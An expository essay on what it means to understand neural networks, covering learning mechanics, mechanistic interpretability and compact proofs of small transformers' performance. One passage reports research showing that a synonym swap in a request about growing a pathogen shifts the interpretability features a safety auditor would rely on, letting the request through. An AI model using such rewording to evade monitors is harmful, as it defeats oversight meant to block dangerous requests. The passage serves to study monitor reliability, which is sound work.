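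Some of the information a large network stores must be incompressible. A language model that can name the capitals of the fifty American states has to store fifty facts, and no short rule generates them. The procedure it uses to retrieve a capital may still have a short description, such as finding the state first and then its capital.

We can also have the recipe without knowing what it produces. The recipe has to include the data, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed, but someone still has to work out the result. Saxe and colleagues did this for the linear network that learned about canaries and oaks, and their account is a good example of meeting Lillicrap and Kording's standard. Nobody can yet do the same for a network that recognises photographs.

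### Understanding with a network, and whether the network understands

Scientists often use a network to study something else, such as skin cancer. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that whether the network helps them understand the phenomenon depends more on the strength of the independent evidence linking the two than on the network's complexity. Knowing every weight would not supply this evidence if it were missing. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if its weights remain obscure.

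Räz and Beisbart replied in 2022 that this works only for a weak notion of understanding. They argued that if understanding skin cancer means being able to explain it, our ignorance of the network does limit what we can learn from it. The two positions are closer than they look. An accurate classifier shows that photographs contain enough information to identify most skin cancers, and we can learn that without knowing how the network works. But a doctor who wants to know which visible property indicates cancer has to find out what the network responds to.

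Whether the network itself understands anything is a separate question. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. Freeborn argues that deep networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured, made up of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles.

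A network could meet Freeborn's conditions for understanding chess without anyone knowing how it plays. And people completely understand how the two-unit networks for exclusive or (XOR) work, whether or not those networks understand anything.

### Learning mechanics

The most ambitious recent version of the recipe standard is learning mechanics, the programme that Simon and colleagues set out in April 2026. They want a theory that starts from the equations of training, makes quantitative claims and survives experimental tests. It should describe the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights together. It should also be simple enough to give insight, useful to engineers and explicit about where it fails. These aims can conflict, and Simon and colleagues are willing to give up detail, because a theory that kept every detail would be as complex as the network it describes.

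They also prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, the only certain bound on the number of heads is 0 to 1,000, while an average-case prediction is 500, give or take about 16. Much of classical learning theory resembles the certain bound. Barron's error bound, for example, guaranteed nothing for a network of ordinary size. The average-case prediction is far more informative, but someone who worries about rare disasters may still want the bound.

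Such a theory can explain a rule of thumb about batch size, the number of examples used for each training step, and adapt it to other optimisers. If an engineer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and takes half as many steps, ordinary stochastic gradient descent often follows nearly the same path. Theorists explain this by approximating the steps with a continuous random process. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, they use a similar argument to suggest raising the learning rate by a factor of √2 instead.

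The engineer can use this rule without knowing what any unit represents. That is a strength, but it also leads to a limitation. Simon and colleagues admit that learning mechanics "will be too low-level" to settle questions of meaning on its own. They point out that nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Karkada and colleagues' theory of the months gets closer to meaning, because it derives a circle from word statistics, but a person still has to recognise that the twelve words on the circle are months and that the circle stands for the year.

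Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and add a "psychology" of a model's abilities, personality and goals. They match these roughly to Marr's implementation, algorithmic and computational levels, respectively. The match is loose because Marr's levels describe a finished system, while learning mechanics is mainly about how the system came to be.

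### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the features and algorithms of a trained network. According to Simon and colleagues, its researchers have not agreed on what counts as a mechanistic description. Many of them assume that features correspond to directions, that each mechanism occupies a limited part of the network, that few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. Learning mechanics could help by working out when training makes these assumptions true.

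The field has recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions for particular problems. The pragmatic camp would count a feature that reliably reveals dangerous requests as a success even if no one understood the rest of the network. An ambitious researcher would also want to know how the network computes and uses that feature.

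Even the pragmatic standard requires explanations to be stable. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the networks that researchers often use as readable substitutes for parts of a language model. It describes a sentence about growing a pathogen whose most active features concern biological cultures. After a small rewording, the features concern workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

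Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined. For one type of substitute, the average overlap across layers was 0.37 in GPT-2, or about 11 shared features out of 20, and 0.78 in Gemma 2 2B, or between 17 and 18.

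They also measured how far a substitute's output can stray from the original's when words in the input change. An adversarial search finds an error that actually occurs, and a formal verifier proves a limit that no error can exceed within the set of changes considered. The true worst case lies between the two. Both numbers rose in GPT-2's later layers, so a weak verifier doesn't fully explain the higher limits there. Training one substitute to satisfy the verifier lowered the proven limit by about 90%, but the proof still guaranteed the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

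Some of this instability comes from the language model itself. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-word replacements, and a faithful explanation should change when the prediction does. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time, because current verifiers cannot track a set of reworded sentences through the whole network.

### Proofs about one trained network

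Capacity theorems prove that good parameters exist, whereas *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves results about the parameters that training produced.

They trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no ReLU units. They trained 151 of these from different random starts, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and examined one closely:

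1. The last position attends to all four numbers. The attention score depends almost entirely on the size of the number and rises by about 1.24 for each step up, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39.
2. The head copies what it attends to. Copying works for numbers from about 7 upwards.
3. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the position-dependent part of the attention scores left the average accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.93%.

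A compact proof turns this account into a guarantee. It consists of a theorem that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this architecture, and a record of running that program on the trained weights. The record is by far the longer part, so the number of operations the program performs measures the length of the proof.

The obvious program, brute force, runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences (about 16.8 million) and counts the correct answers. The result is exact, and getting it requires no understanding of the network.

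A second proof, called cubic because its length grows with the cube of the range of numbers, avoids checking most of these cases. Take the sequence 5, 12, 40, 23. Whether 40 scores higher than a given wrong answer depends on a sum with one term for each position. If we ignore the small effects of position, either replacing 5 by 12 or replacing 12 by 5 must give a sequence that is no easier for the network than the original. So if the network gets both 12, 12, 40, 23 and 5, 5, 40, 23 right, it also gets 5, 12, 40, 23 right. The program then needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, using the worst-case order for each.

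Shorter proofs rely on more of the mechanism. Because attention depends on size, for example, a program can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst about the whole group. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. These are some of the results:

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
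| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Simplified attention scores, quadratic | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column gives the number of values one would still have to measure if the structure assumed in the proof were correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so one would have to measure all 64 outputs for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values.

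In the table, shorter proofs generally used more of the mechanism but gave looser bounds, because the account of the mechanism is only approximately true and every simplification discards some detail. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same type and length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores fitted the simple account better.

The biggest saving comes with the cubic proof, which is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof. Much of that saving is due to a property of the architecture that every trained network of this kind shares. Using the learned mechanism in detail made the proof another 16 times shorter, but lowered the accuracy it could guarantee by about 25 percentage points. This is evidence that understanding shortens proofs, but the part of the saving that depends on the trained weights is smaller than the overall figures suggest.

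How one combines partial knowledge also matters. Suppose one quantity equals y and another equals −y, for any y from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0, but minimising them separately gives 0 and −10, a total of −10. The sub-cubic proof avoids this error by moving the part that depends on y from one quantity to the other before minimising. Without this step, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

No such remedy exists yet for noise. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues could simplify the table of attention scores as a whole. But when they simplified each of the matrices that produce it and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the error bound became orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee trivial.

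The proofs extended to longer lists. For networks trained on 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which no computer could carry out. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average of 88.4%.

### From the largest number to harder tasks

Two follow-ups dealt with networks that have ReLU units. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied the networks that Zhong and colleagues called pizzas. Earlier work had shown what the ReLU units achieve by trying every input, but not how they do it. The explanation turned out to involve an integral:

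∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

where φ runs over a full circle from −π to π, and k sets the frequency. The right-hand side is the score for answer c that a network needs, apart from a factor that depends on a − b. Each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve on the left, and the sum over the units approximates the integral.

This resembles the staircase in the simplest proof of universal approximation, except that the positions and widths of the rectangles come from trained weights. The explanation also let Yip and colleagues bound the error of this step without trying every pair of numbers. They counted a bound as informative if it proved that the error was smaller than the quantity itself. This is a weak standard, but the only alternative that needs no explanation is brute force.

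In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of how trained networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had given different explanations, and the team proposed a third, based on sets of vectors that the rearrangements permute. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation and checks how far it scores the correct answer above the others. It then bounds how far the real network departs from the idealised one. Where the departure is too small to change the answer, the real network must be right.

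The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, and computing that guarantee was about three times faster than brute force. Attempts to get a useful guarantee from the older explanations alone failed. This favours the new explanation, although a failure to turn an explanation into a proof can also reflect the researchers' lack of ingenuity.

The program has to remain valid even if the explanation it receives is false, so a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but never make it too high. Flexible alignment maps offer no such protection. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But a tight guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is the only one, since two different explanations might both lead to short proofs.

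People had to write all these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how one could generate them from a crosscoder, a trained tool that describes many layers of a network with a single set of features. At each layer, the proof bounds the error by

new bound = K × old bound + error added in this layer

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the bound reaches about 10 after ten layers. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for single layers of units, but none for the whole model.

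The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' work, has since tried replacing worst-case proofs with average-case estimates. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output over random inputs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For a single ReLU unit whose weighted sum follows a standard bell curve, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling would take about 3,400 random samples for a typical error of 0.01.

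In a deep network, the sums in later layers don't follow bell curves exactly, so the algorithm carries a summary of their averages, correlations and higher-order corrections from layer to layer. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It uses the weights of one particular network, whereas many results about infinite width average over possible networks. But those weights were random and untrained, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on networks whose weights contain the structure that training creates. Its estimates also come without a guarantee for each network.

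All these methods need an exact statement of the task, which is possible for tasks like finding the largest of four numbers or adding modulo 59. Nobody can define "contains a dog" exactly, so a proof about an image classifier would have to start from a set of labelled images, and its guarantee would cover only those images.

### One network, three kinds of knowledge

The network that outputs the largest of four numbers is simple enough that we can compare the standards on it directly. The middle row describes what a hypothetical theory of its training would offer, since the closest existing result is probably Han and Ghoshdastidar's analysis of a transformer that detects a single symbol.

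| What we have | What we could predict | What we could change | What we could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capacity theorem | That one attention head can be enough | The architecture | A network built by hand |
| A theory of training | What the network learns first and learns badly | The data, the starting weights or the learning rate | Typical results over many training runs |
| An account of the mechanism | Which inputs are risky and what removing a part does | Particular weights | This network, on every input |

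A capacity proof could give the number t an attention score of 10t and have the head copy whatever it attends to. For the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the number 40 then gets 99.99% of the attention. The trained network uses the same method, so here the obvious construction is a good guide to the mechanism. But we know this only because Gross and colleagues examined the trained network. A network with ReLU units could instead find the maximum by comparing numbers in pairs and keeping the larger each time, since the larger of a and b is b + ReLU(a − b).

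The trained network also has weaknesses that the construction lacks. Because its scores rise by only about 1.24 per step, 40 gets just 53% of the attention in that sequence. Based on the average size of the weights, the copied signal for 40 exceeds the one for 39 by only about 1.5. The last number also influences the output directly, with a typical strength of about 2.5, so the network might fail on this sequence.

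An account of the mechanism also predicts the effect of changes nobody trained the network for. If we reversed the sign of the attention scores, the head should attend to the smallest number. The network should then output the smallest number whenever that number is at least 7, which is true of about 63% of sequences. An experiment could easily show this prediction to be wrong, so it tests the account better than another plausible description of the weights would.

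The training data probably explain why the network copies small numbers badly, which neither the construction nor the mechanism explains. In a random sequence of four numbers, 63 is the largest about 6% of the time, while 6 is the largest about once in 15,000 sequences, so very few training examples require the network to copy a 6. If this is the cause, adding more sequences of small numbers should fix the weakness without changing the architecture.

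Gross and colleagues worked out their account on one network and then found that it held for all 151, so they didn't have to reverse-engineer the other 150. A capacity theorem gives no reason to expect such agreement, and studying a single mechanism can't establish it either. A theory of training should explain why different random starts led to the same algorithm.
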